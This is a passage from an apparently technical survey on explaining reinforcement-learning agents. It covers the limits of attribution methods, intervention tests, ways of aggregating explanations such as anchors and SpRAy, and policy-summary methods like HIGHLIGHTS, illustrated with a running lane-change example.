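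Averaging only over visited states avoids the trap because the artificial signs never come up. Each feature then gets 0.25 for the manipulated vehicle, but the original vehicle, which ignores distances, gets the same values. Neither baseline distinguishes the two vehicles. Changing the signs to impossible combinations wouldn't distinguish them either, since both follow the arrow there.

### Limits that no choice of method removes

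Better attribution methods can't solve all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, two of the conditions that define Shapley values. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions.

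According to the theorem, for every complete and linear method, a model can combine any attribution for a feature with any response of its output to small changes in that feature. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

For example, suppose an agent's probability of braking depends only on the distance to the car ahead. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the probability at the current distance minus the average probability over the baseline distances. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the attribution is 0.2. Two agents can share these values, and so get the same attribution, even if one becomes more likely to brake as the gap shrinks from its current value and the other becomes less likely. This is possible as long as their behavior at other distances brings both averages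 to 0.4.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that typical trained agents behave this way. It also covers only conclusions drawn from the attribution alone, so other information about the model can still answer the question. The most direct way to get that information is to choose a specific question and run the model on inputs that test it. For example, we can shrink the gap and check whether the agent brakes more.

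*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In Pong, for example, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together so closely that one successful agent could rely mainly on the ball and another mainly on the paddle. A ranking that stays the same for both agents is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the order of the two objects open. Distinguishing the agents requires an experiment that separates the ball from the paddle.

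### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The check that follows from all this is simple:

1. Choose a state and compute the attribution, noting the question and the baseline.
2. Write down what should happen to the action if each feature changes, including features that supposedly don't matter.
3. Make each change in the environment, leaving everything else alone, and run the policy.
4. Count the correct predictions over many states, and compare the total with what a simple guess would achieve.

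Writing the prediction down first matters because people can explain almost any attribution once they have seen it. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values for a taxi's two coordinates and still gave a plausible reason why one mattered more than the other. They corrected the error in 2025.

The third step is harder than it looks because an intervention can change more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues warn of these "fat-hand" interventions. For example, moving the player in Amidar also changes its distance to every enemy.

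For the driving agent, we can use Shapley values for the action taken, with visited states as the baseline. We predict that switching a feature will change the action if its Shapley value is above 0.05, and that it won't otherwise. The table covers the four clear-weather states, which are equally common.

| State in clear weather | Action | Values for slow car, lane, fog | Switches that change the action | Correct predictions |
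|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car, lane free | change lane | 0.373, 0.373, −0.004 | slow car; lane | 3 of 3 |
| Slow car, lane occupied | stay | −0.124, 0.373, 0.008 | lane; fog | 2 of 3 |
| No slow car, lane free | stay | 0.373, −0.124, 0.008 | slow car; fog | 2 of 3 |
| No slow car, lane occupied | stay | 0.124, 0.124, 0.009 | fog | 0 of 3 |

The total is 7 out of 12, the same score someone would get by ignoring the attributions and always predicting a change.

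Three of the five misses come from fog, which makes the agent change lanes in every state where it was staying, although the attributions give fog almost no weight. The other two come from the last state, where switching only the slow car or only the free lane doesn't change the action because the agent needs both. Switching both does, so it is worth testing combinations whenever an attribution divides the credit between several features.

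The results also show which explanations can go into a global account. "It changed lane because there was a slow car and the left lane was free" passes every test in clear weather, so it can be included if the account limits it to clear weather. "It stayed because there was no slow car and the left lane was occupied" fails because it doesn't mention that the air was clear, so it should be left out.

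A real agent has too many states and features to test them all, so the hit rate is an estimate. Estimating it requires the same care as estimating a fidelity score, both in sampling and in handling states from the same episode.

### What the action is for

Even an attribution that passes every test covers only what led to the action. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a list of the features behind an action leaves out how the action serves the agent's later aims and how the agent would deal with what follows. The driving agent might change lane to overtake a slow car or to reach an exit on the left. The attribution would be the same either way, since it depends only on the inputs and the probability of changing lane.

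Performance attributions take later rewards into account, but they still divide a total among the features of the present state. Other methods explain a decision by what comes after it. In automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of steps in advance, researchers justify a step by linking it to the later steps it makes possible. Reward decomposition splits the expected return into its sources, such as speed and safety.

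Luss and colleagues instead identify intermediate goals from how the policy moves between states. They group states that the policy connects by likely paths, then pick out the states that many paths pass through on the way out of each group. In a grid world with four rooms, these states are the doorways. An attribution for a single step might highlight the agent's two coordinates, while this method shows that the agent is heading for a doorway.

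## Combining attributions across states

The simplest way to turn many attributions into a global account is to average them. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be states from a stated distribution, and let $\phi_i(s)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ in state $s$. We assume that these attributions have passed the tests described above. The *signed mean* keeps their plus and minus signs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i(s_k)$$

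The *mean absolute value* drops the signs, so a strong push in either direction counts as importance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(s_k)\bigr|$$

Most bar charts of feature importance show the mean absolute value.

Averaging the attributions takes almost no computation, but calculating them can take a lot. An exact Shapley value requires the payoff for every subset of the features. With $N$ features there are $2^N$ subsets, so 1,000 states require up to 8,000 payoffs for three features and about a billion for twenty.

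### Three policies with one importance chart

To see what averages lose, consider the driving example without fog. The agent changes lane when there is a slow car ahead (S) and the left lane is free (F), and otherwise stays. Each condition holds in half of the states, independently of the other. We explain the probability of changing lane in every state, even when the agent stays, so a positive value always means that a feature raises that probability.

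In the state where both conditions hold, the Shapley value of S (the slow car) is 3/8. This is the average of two increases in the probability of a lane change. Learning that there is a slow car raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 if we know nothing else, and from 1/2 to 1 if we already know that the left lane is free.

This "both" policy can be compared with two others. An "exactly one" policy changes lane when only one of the conditions holds. A "coin-flip" policy always changes lane if both hold, never if neither does, and half the time if only one does. The table gives the Shapley values of S.

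| Slow car? | Left lane free? | "Both" | "Exactly one" | "Coin-flip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3/8 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| yes | no | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| no | yes | −3/8 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| no | no | −1/8 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

F has the same averages as S under all three policies, so the policies' importance charts are identical. Readers therefore can't use the charts to tell the sensible driver from the "exactly one" policy, which, when behind a slow car, moves left only if the left lane is occupied.

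The signed means are zero because of the general result by Beechey and colleagues mentioned earlier. Averaging only over states where the agent changes lane could avoid the zeros, but it can mislead in a different way. Under the "exactly one" policy, S gets +1/4 in both of those states, although only one of them has a slow car. Someone who saw the average would probably conclude that slow cars make this agent change lane.

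Averages also understate the importance of rare conditions. If we add the fog back, in 1% of visited states, the mean absolute values are about 0.25 for the slow car, 0.25 for the free lane and 0.015 for fog. Fog overrides both other features, but its bar is about one seventeenth as long as theirs.

### Measuring the effect on decisions directly

*Permutation importance* measures how much a feature affects the agent's decisions across all states, without averaging attributions. We shuffle that feature's values among the recorded states, leave the other features unchanged, and count how often the action changes. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies this method to policies that choose medical treatments.

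Shuffling S changes the action in a quarter of states under the "both" policy and in half of them under the "exactly one" policy, so the measure distinguishes these two policies. It doesn't distinguish "both" from "coin-flip", because shuffling S under "coin-flip" also shifts the probability of a lane change by an average of 1/4.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, study a related measure for whole sets of features. The *global relevance* of a set $K$ is the chance that two inputs get the same decision if they agree on the features in $K$:

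$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D,\; z \sim D(\cdot \mid z_K = x_K)}\bigl[f(x) = f(z)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, which we treat as a policy with two actions. We draw an input $x$ from the distribution $D$, then draw $z$ from $D$ but with $x$'s values for the features in $K$.

Under the "both" policy, two states without a slow car always get the same action, while two states with a slow car get the same action half the time. The global relevance of S is therefore 3/4. Under the "exactly one" policy, knowing S does not help predict the action, so the relevance is 1/2. Koriche and Bounia define the measure for classifiers with a fixed output, but we can extend it to the "coin-flip" policy by drawing an action separately for each state.

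| Features in $K$ | "Both" | "Exactly one" | "Coin-flip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| S and F | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

All three policies now look different. The middle column also shows why searching for the best set is hard. A greedy search adds whichever single feature helps most, but under the "exactly one" policy neither S nor F helps on its own, so the search has no basis for adding either.

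Koriche and Bounia avoid this problem by writing the decision as a sum of terms. Let $x_S$ and $x_F$ be +1 if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let +1 stand for changing lane and −1 for staying. The "both" policy is then

$$f = -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_S + \tfrac{1}{2}x_F + \tfrac{1}{2}x_S x_F$$

and the "exactly one" policy is $f = -x_S x_F$. Koriche and Bounia prove that the relevance of $K$ is $(1 + W)/2$, where $W$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in $K$, including the constant. For S under the "both" policy, $W = 1/4 + 1/4$, which gives 3/4 again. The "exactly one" policy has no such terms, so $W = 0$ and the relevance is 1/2.

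The algorithm queries the classifier on chosen inputs to find the large coefficients, discards features that contribute little to them, and tries every small set of the remaining features. Given a limit of $k$ features, it returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a set whose relevance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for that size. The running time grows quickly with the size of the explanation because it is polynomial in the number of features, in $\ln(1/\delta)$ and in $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values any feature can take.

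The algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs on artificial classifiers whose output depended on several features jointly, while a greedy search found it in 7 of 120. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets, where the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211. When the greedy search missed, the relevance of its set was at most 0.018 below the best. The greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes on five of the datasets to look for five features. In these tests $\varepsilon$ was 0.35, which is a loose guarantee because relevance can only vary between 0.5 and 1, but the algorithm's actual shortfall was at most 0.004.

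The guarantee assumes that the features are independent and that every combination of their values can occur. Koriche and Bounia prefer this to an earlier approach that evaluates sets of features only on a fixed dataset. They object that a dataset with many features covers a negligible part of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions outside it. With twenty yes-or-no features, 10,000 recorded states cover less than 1% of the combinations.

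The objection is sound if we want to know how a policy would respond to unfamiliar inputs. In recorded games of Pong, for example, the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle would seem to determine the agent's action. But drawing the two heights independently produces mostly positions that never occur in the standard game. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that independence is unrealistic for much real data and leave the general case open. The recorded states are the better choice for a claim about ordinary play.

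Either choice can still leave out rare conditions. In the original driving example, the set containing only S and F has a relevance of 98.5%, even though it omits fog.

### Choosing a varied set of explanations

Another option is to show people a few complete explanations instead of a summary number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and *submodular pick*, a method for choosing which of LIME's explanations to show.

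They arrange the explanations in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$. For text, each feature's overall importance is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

and a set $V$ of explanations scores the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

A second explanation that uses the same features adds nothing to the score. Finding the best set of explanations of a given size is computationally hard, but adding the explanation that raises the score most at each step achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

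Selection is quick, but it requires an explanation for every candidate. On a laptop, one LIME explanation took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about 10 minutes for a large image network. Explaining a thousand candidates would therefore take under 50 minutes for the forest and about a week for the network.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it had learned clues such as header words. People without machine learning expertise saw six explanations for each classifier and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when submodular pick had selected the explanations than when the explanations were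 selected at random.

Suppose each explanation of the driving agent's decisions lists only its two largest attributions, which in clear weather are always the slow car and the free lane. Once the method has picked a clear-weather explanation, only a foggy state can add a new feature, so the method picks one next, however rare fog is. This is an advantage over averaging, but only if the sample includes a foggy state. It also depends on the two-feature limit. Without that limit, every Shapley explanation gives fog some small weight, and a single clear-weather state would count as covering all three features.

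The method selects explanations that cover new features, but it does not account for new ways of using features already covered. Under the "exactly one" policy, any single explanation covers both S and F, so adding explanations of the agent's behavior in the other three states does not raise the score.

### Clustering explanations

Clustering sorts similar explanations into groups and describes each group separately. This would distinguish our three policies. Under the "exactly one" policy, the attributions of S and F are either (1/4, 1/4) or (−1/4, −1/4), so they form two groups. The other two policies each produce four pairs, with different values for each policy. We would still need to look at the states in each group, because the (1/4, 1/4) group contains both the states with only a slow car and those with only a free lane.

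Clustering is especially useful for heat maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes a network that recognizes ships by the wheelhouse in some pictures and by the sails or the bow in others. Its average heat map is brightest in the middle of the picture, which doesn't identify any of these parts.

Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, begins by making a heat map for each input. It uses a technique that passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, which takes one forward and one backward pass per picture. SpRAy then shrinks each map, to 20 by 20 cells in their main experiments, and links it to its nearest neighbors:

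$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if either map is among the other's } k \text{ nearest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the maps fell into completely separate groups, the number of groups would equal the number of zero eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each map. Real groups usually overlap a little, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. People then inspect the groups. Because $W$ is $n \times n$, the clustering takes a lot of computation for very large samples, but Lapuschkin and colleagues report that an analysis takes seconds.

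The researchers tried SpRAy on an older type of image classifier that seemed good at recognizing horses. Of the four groups of maps, one showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain strips added to make pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand, and they confirmed it by filling the strips with other patterns.

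The source tag produced two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. SpRAy compares where the maps are bright, so it can split a single habit across groups. In a game where objects keep moving, this could happen often.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to agents playing Atari Breakout and Video Pinball, using about 95 seconds from a single game of each. In Breakout, the largest group of maps came from the early phase, when the wall of bricks was mostly intact. A small group came from the end, after the agent had dug a tunnel and sent the ball above the wall. In Video Pinball, one group covered the agent's attempts to position the ball near a target at the top right. Two more covered a later phase, when the ball moved repeatedly up and down through a target at the top left, one with the ball high and one with it low. Clustering the game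 images instead of the maps produced many more groups, and they were smaller.

These clusters are mainly phases of one recorded game. They are a helpful index to that recording, but other games might contain other phases. The most striking discovery about the Pinball agent was that it had learned to score by nudging the table, without using the flippers. The researchers found this by reading heat maps and watching the game, not by clustering.

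### Clustering the decisions of a network controller

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, clustered explanations across many more episodes. Their agent controls which base stations a mobile device connects to, in a simulation with three devices and three stations. Its input is 13 numbers, such as signal strengths and how busy each station is, and it can connect to or disconnect from one station at a time.

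The agent's explanations come from the policy itself. For each action $a$, the network computes a weight $\theta_i^a(x)$ for every input $x_i$, multiplies each input by its weight, and adds up the results plus a constant. The weights can change from state to state, but a penalty during training discourages abrupt changes. The agent's mean return was 1.780, close to the 1.803 of an ordinary neural network and higher than the 1.428 of the best existing hand-written rule.

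Nowosadko and colleagues then calculated a *sway score* for each input, where $a^*$ is the chosen action:

$$s_i(x) = \theta_i^{a^*}(x)\,x_i - \max_{a \neq a^*} \theta_i^{a}(x)\,x_i$$

The score is positive if the input favored the chosen action more than it favored any alternative. The closest alternative may differ between inputs, so the scores don't generally add up to the chosen action's lead over the runner-up.

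They ran the agent for 15 episodes of 1,200 timesteps each and discarded attempts to connect to stations that were out of range. They then grouped the sway scores for each action with *k-means*, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centers and moves the centers until the groups stop changing. They tried two to six groups and kept the number with the highest *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest. Because the score is defined only for two or more groups, the procedure always splits an action's decisions, even if they are all alike.

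For connecting to or disconnecting from station 3, the best clustering had two groups and a silhouette score of 0.433. In one group, the signal from station 2 and the number of devices on station 3 counted against the action. In the other, only the signal from station 1 and the connection to station 1 contributed much. Nowosadko and colleagues found this surprising for a decision about station 3 and attributed it to weak structure in that group, so its average may not represent a real pattern of decisions.

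Agents trained with a stronger penalty on abrupt changes produced clearer groups but earned lower returns. The structure in the explanations therefore depends partly on a training choice.

### What agreement between methods can show

Nowosadko and colleagues checked their result against three established attribution methods by comparing how each ranked the inputs for each action. Their rankings agreed strongly with those from DeepLift and InputXGradient, but weakly at best with those from GradSHAP.

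Strong agreement makes a programming error less likely and shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of one method. But related methods can agree because they calculate nearly the same thing. InputXGradient multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. In this agent, that rate is close to $\theta_i^a(x)$ as long as the weights change slowly, so the resulting products are nearly the same as those that make up the sway scores. Agreement was therefore likely whether or not the groups were meaningful.

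The comparison also didn't test the groups, because Nowosadko and colleagues averaged the sway scores over them to get one ranking per action. This averaging removes the distinctions that clustering had preserved. Similarly, several methods could all rate S and F as equally important to the driving agent, and we still wouldn't know which of the three policies it follows.

Weak agreement is just as hard to interpret. GradSHAP averages over a set of reference inputs, so it may be measuring something different. Changing the baseline had a similar effect on the driving agent's attributions. Changing the inputs, as in the earlier test, would show which ranking better describes the agent.

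### Explanations that state where they apply

The methods so far leave people to guess how far each explanation extends. An *anchor* is a rule that includes its own conditions, such as "if there is no slow car, the agent stays". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define two measures for a rule $A$ that explains the decision in state $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{P}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)\bigr] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{P}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

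Precision is how often the decision is the same when the rule's conditions hold, and coverage is how often they hold. The method looks for the rule with the most coverage whose precision is at least a chosen threshold, usually 95%. It adds one condition at a time, keeps several promising rules, and samples more inputs until it can identify the best ones with enough statistical confidence. Each explanation in the paper took a few seconds to a few minutes.

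To describe a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues greedily pick the anchors that together cover the most cases. For one model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a typical anchor applied to only 4.8% of cases, and even ten well-chosen anchors could cover only about half.

In one study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course used explanations to predict a model's answers on new cases, with the option to say "I don't know". After one anchor, 93% to 100% of their predictions were right, depending on the task, compared with 57.5% to 98.1% after one LIME explanation. But they made predictions in only 25% to 43% of cases after an anchor, compared with 54% to 89% after a LIME explanation. Adding explanations didn't always help. On a task about predicting income, the share of correct predictions fell from 100% after one anchor to 87.4% after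 two.

For the driving agent with 1% fog, three anchors meet the 95% threshold and together cover every visited state.

| Anchor | Action | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slow car | stay | 99% | 50% |
| Left lane occupied | stay | 99% | 50% |
| Slow car and left lane free | change lane | 100% | 25% |

This account is wrong in three quarters of foggy states. The anchor "if there is fog, the agent changes lane" is perfectly precise, but a greedy search would never pick it because the other three anchors already cover every state. In fog, it contradicts one "stay" anchor when there is no slow car and the other when the lane is occupied. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest investigating such conflicts and perhaps raising the precision threshold. At a threshold of 99.5%, the two "stay" anchors need the extra condition "no fog". The three rules then leave 0.75% of states uncovered, and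 the fog anchor covers these. But confirming a precision of 99.5% takes about 600 states without an exception, by the $3/n$ rule.

Software shortcuts can also affect which anchors people see. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), calculating coverage for text can take a lot of computation, so the standard code looks for the shortest rule instead. For example, in fog behind a slow car with the left lane free, the shortest anchor is "fog", which covers 1% of states. "Slow car and left lane free" has one more condition but covers 25%.

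*STACHE* presents an exact method for deterministic policies with discrete inputs. Starting from one state, the method changes one feature by one step at a time and continues as long as the action stays the same. The states it reaches form a *robustness region*. It also reports the smallest changes that alter the action. The search runs the policy on every state in the region and along its edge, so computation grows with the size of the region. For large regions, a shorter version stops at the nearest changes that alter the action.

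In a simulated taxi game, a well-trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger had a region of three states that differed only in the passenger's destination. Its decision to drive south towards another passenger had a region of 125 states. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way in that second situation, and its region contained a single state. A small region can therefore reflect either precision or confusion, so average region size would be a poor measure of a policy's quality.

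STACHE explains single decisions, but its regions are easy to join. We can start from any state, find its region, pick a state outside the regions found so far, and repeat until every state is covered. For the driving agent, this gives one region of three clear-weather states where it stays and another of five states where it changes lane. Starting from the clear state with no slow car and the left lane occupied, the search finds on its first step that adding fog makes the agent change lane, even if no recorded run contained fog.

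Covering every state makes the result exact but limits the method to small environments. The result doesn't show how often each state occurs, and it depends on people choosing meaningful features, so it is much less useful for agents that see raw pixels. A region of thousands of states would have to be summarized for people to read it, and the summary could introduce new errors.

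## Summarising a policy by selected scenes

We can show people what the agent does in a few selected situations instead of combining explanations. This works even for agents that see raw pixels, because people can understand a video clip without a list of features. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, video was also the only explanation that clearly helped. The hard part is choosing the clips, since a full recording takes too long to watch and is mostly routine.

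### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed choosing the moments when the agent's decision matters most. They measure the *importance* of a state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The importance is low when a car can take either of two turns and arrive at about the same time, and high when missing a highway exit would mean a long detour.

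In their experiments, a summary contained 5 scenes of 40 consecutive states each, taken from 50 simulated games. At every step of a game, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the current state and action to a running record of the last 40.
2. It calculates the state's importance from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than 5 scenes, it gives the state a place. If the summary is full, the state replaces the least important one, provided that it is more important.
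4. After 10 more steps, it saves the running record as the scene for that state. The scene therefore shows 29 earlier states, the chosen state and 10 later ones.
5. After choosing a state, it considers no others for about 50 steps, so that scenes don't overlap.

Because of the last rule, the chosen state isn't always the most important one in its scene. If a ghost is closing in on Pac-Man and importance rises with every step, the algorithm selects the first state that qualifies and skips the more important ones right after it.

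The most important states may also be nearly identical, so the summary may show the same situation five times. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary rather than with the least important one. The new state can replace only that similar state, and only if the new state is more important.

For example, suppose the budget is three scenes and five states arrive with importance 1, 12, 55, 58 and 60. The last three are nearly alike, and the states are far enough apart in time that the waiting rule doesn't matter.

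| Newly arrived | HIGHLIGHTS keeps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 12, 55 | 1, 12, 55 | 1, 12, 55 |
| 58 | 12, 55, 58 | 1, 12, 58 |
| 60 | 55, 58, 60 | 1, 12, 60 |

The diverse version shows three different situations only because of the order in which the states arrived. If the three similar states had come first, they would have filled the summary, and neither 12 nor 1 could have replaced any of them. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, avoided this problem by recording 10,000 steps, ranking the states, and going down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary. In our example, this gives 60, 12 and 1 whatever order the states arrive in.

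### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents for the game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. People watched summaries of two agents side by side, without seeing the scores, and picked the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

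In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of the first scenes the agent encountered, and summaries of random scenes. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first scenes, and 2.38 times as high as with random scenes. If people chose correctly half the time with the other summaries, these ratios would mean they chose correctly 92% and 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

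The first scenes were especially misleading for the easiest pair to tell apart, the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games. The best agent apparently took more risks early in the game, and people expected it to die soon. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random scenes only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the best and worst were easy to tell apart even with random scenes.

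The second experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random scenes, with 48 new participants. Diversity raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained their choice by citing a scene in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Diversity made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Both versions beat random scenes, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

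In the second experiment, people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random scenes, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it left out.

These experiments show that people can use the scenes to compare agents. Predicting what an agent will do next is a harder task, which Amir and Amir left for later work.

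### Dangers the agent does not recognize

Importance is calculated from the agent's own Q-values, so Amir and Amir concede that a poor agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important. The table illustrates this problem with example Q-values for the driving agent in three states with a slow car ahead. In fog, the agent wrongly expects changing lanes to be slightly better than staying, even when there is a car in the left lane.

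| State | Expected return from changing lane | Expected return from staying | Importance | Actual return from changing lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, left lane free | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Clear, left lane occupied | −90 | 4 | 94 | −90 |
| Fog, left lane occupied | 5 | 4 | 1 | −90 |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the agent waiting behind a slow car in clear weather, because the agent predicts that moving left would be disastrous. It would leave out the foggy state, where the agent causes the crash. Simulating more episodes reduces the chance of missing fog altogether, but it doesn't raise the importance of the foggy states. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV may not help, because it would probably compare the foggy state with the most similar scene in the summary, the same traffic in clear weather. The foggy state has an importance of 1, too low to replace a scene with an importance of 94.

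Some mistakes can still appear in the summary. If the agent estimated a return of 60 from changing lane in fog, the importance would be 56 and the scene would have a good chance of being included. The summary is most likely to miss scenes where the agent wrongly estimates that its choice hardly matters. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if at least one agent had learned about the danger.

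The formula also works badly when there are many possible actions, since the worst one may be irrelevant. Huber and colleagues had this problem with the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine joystick actions, some of them interchangeable. Two of their three agents rarely used certain actions, so the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. They therefore measured importance as the gap between the best and second-best actions. But this measure can understate a state's importance when two actions are equally good and the rest are terrible. If "left" and "up-left" are both worth 60 and the other seven actions are worth 0, the original formula gives 60 and the new one gives 0.

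*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several criteria that don't depend on a gap between Q-values, including how often the agent visits a situation and how confident or indecisive it is there. Choosing the least visited states would bring up fog immediately, along with many rare states that aren't worth showing.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, developed a similar method with a different view of what a missing scene means. Their *critical states* are those where the agent greatly prefers a few actions to all the others. They give two definitions. In one, a state is critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on a few actions. In the other, it is critical if the best action is much better than the average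 one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a chosen threshold. Comparing the highest action value with the average separates states that HIGHLIGHTS treats alike. If four of five actions are worth 10 and one is worth 0, the gap is 2, but if one is worth 10 and the other four are worth 0, the gap is 8. The HIGHLIGHTS formula gives 10 in both cases.

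The entropy definition needs a suitable training method, because an ordinary agent may end up choosing one action with near certainty in every state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible, so the agents acted decisively only where doing so increased their reward. Even then, they found the definition based on Q-values more reliable.

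They propose two uses for the critical states. Before deployment, people can reject a policy if it takes a wrong action in a critical state, treats a harmless state as critical, or lacks a kind of critical state they consider essential. During use, they can take control in any dangerous situation that was missing from the critical states. Under this approach, the lack of foggy scenes in the driving agent's summary would be a warning.

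That only works if people notice what is missing. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and hand-made sets of critical states for Pong. When one scene showed the agent making a wrong move, people trusted it much less. When the set lacked an essential scene, in which the paddle has to move up at once to reach the ball, people's stated trust did not fall significantly. They took control somewhat more often, but this was a weak trend ($p = 0.11$). Pong is a simple game, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the agent could handle similar situations.

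A second study, with 60 people, used two trained policies for highway driving. The better one crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations. To choose the scenes, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, sorted the most critical 10% into ten clusters, and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. Other participants saw a one-minute recording or ten random states.

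Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy. They also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging because crash rates alone barely distinguish the two policies. However, ten scenes can't represent everything a policy treats as critical, so if a situation is missing from the summary, that is a reason to investigate it but doesn't prove that the agent overlooks it.

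### Scenes for reconstructing the policy

Another approach starts from the people watching. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the scenes that would best allow a viewer to work out the rest of the policy. If $T$ is a set of $k$ examples, $M$ is a model of how the viewer reasons, and $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that this viewer would infer, the goal is

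$$\max_{T:\,|T|=k} \rho\bigl(\hat\pi(T,M),\, \pi\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the inferred policy is to the real one.

They consider two kinds of viewer. One assumes that the agent will do what it did in similar states, as in imitation learning. The other infers what the agent is being rewarded for and then works out what an agent with those rewards would do, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

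For an imitating viewer, the method needs only the agent's actions, not its Q-values, so it doesn't matter whether those values reflect a danger. A viewer who has seen the driving agent only in clear weather would be wrong about three of the four foggy states. If each distinct state counts once, adding a foggy scene improves the reconstruction a lot. But if states are weighted by how often they occur, fog contributes at most 0.75% of errors, and the method may again leave out the foggy scene.

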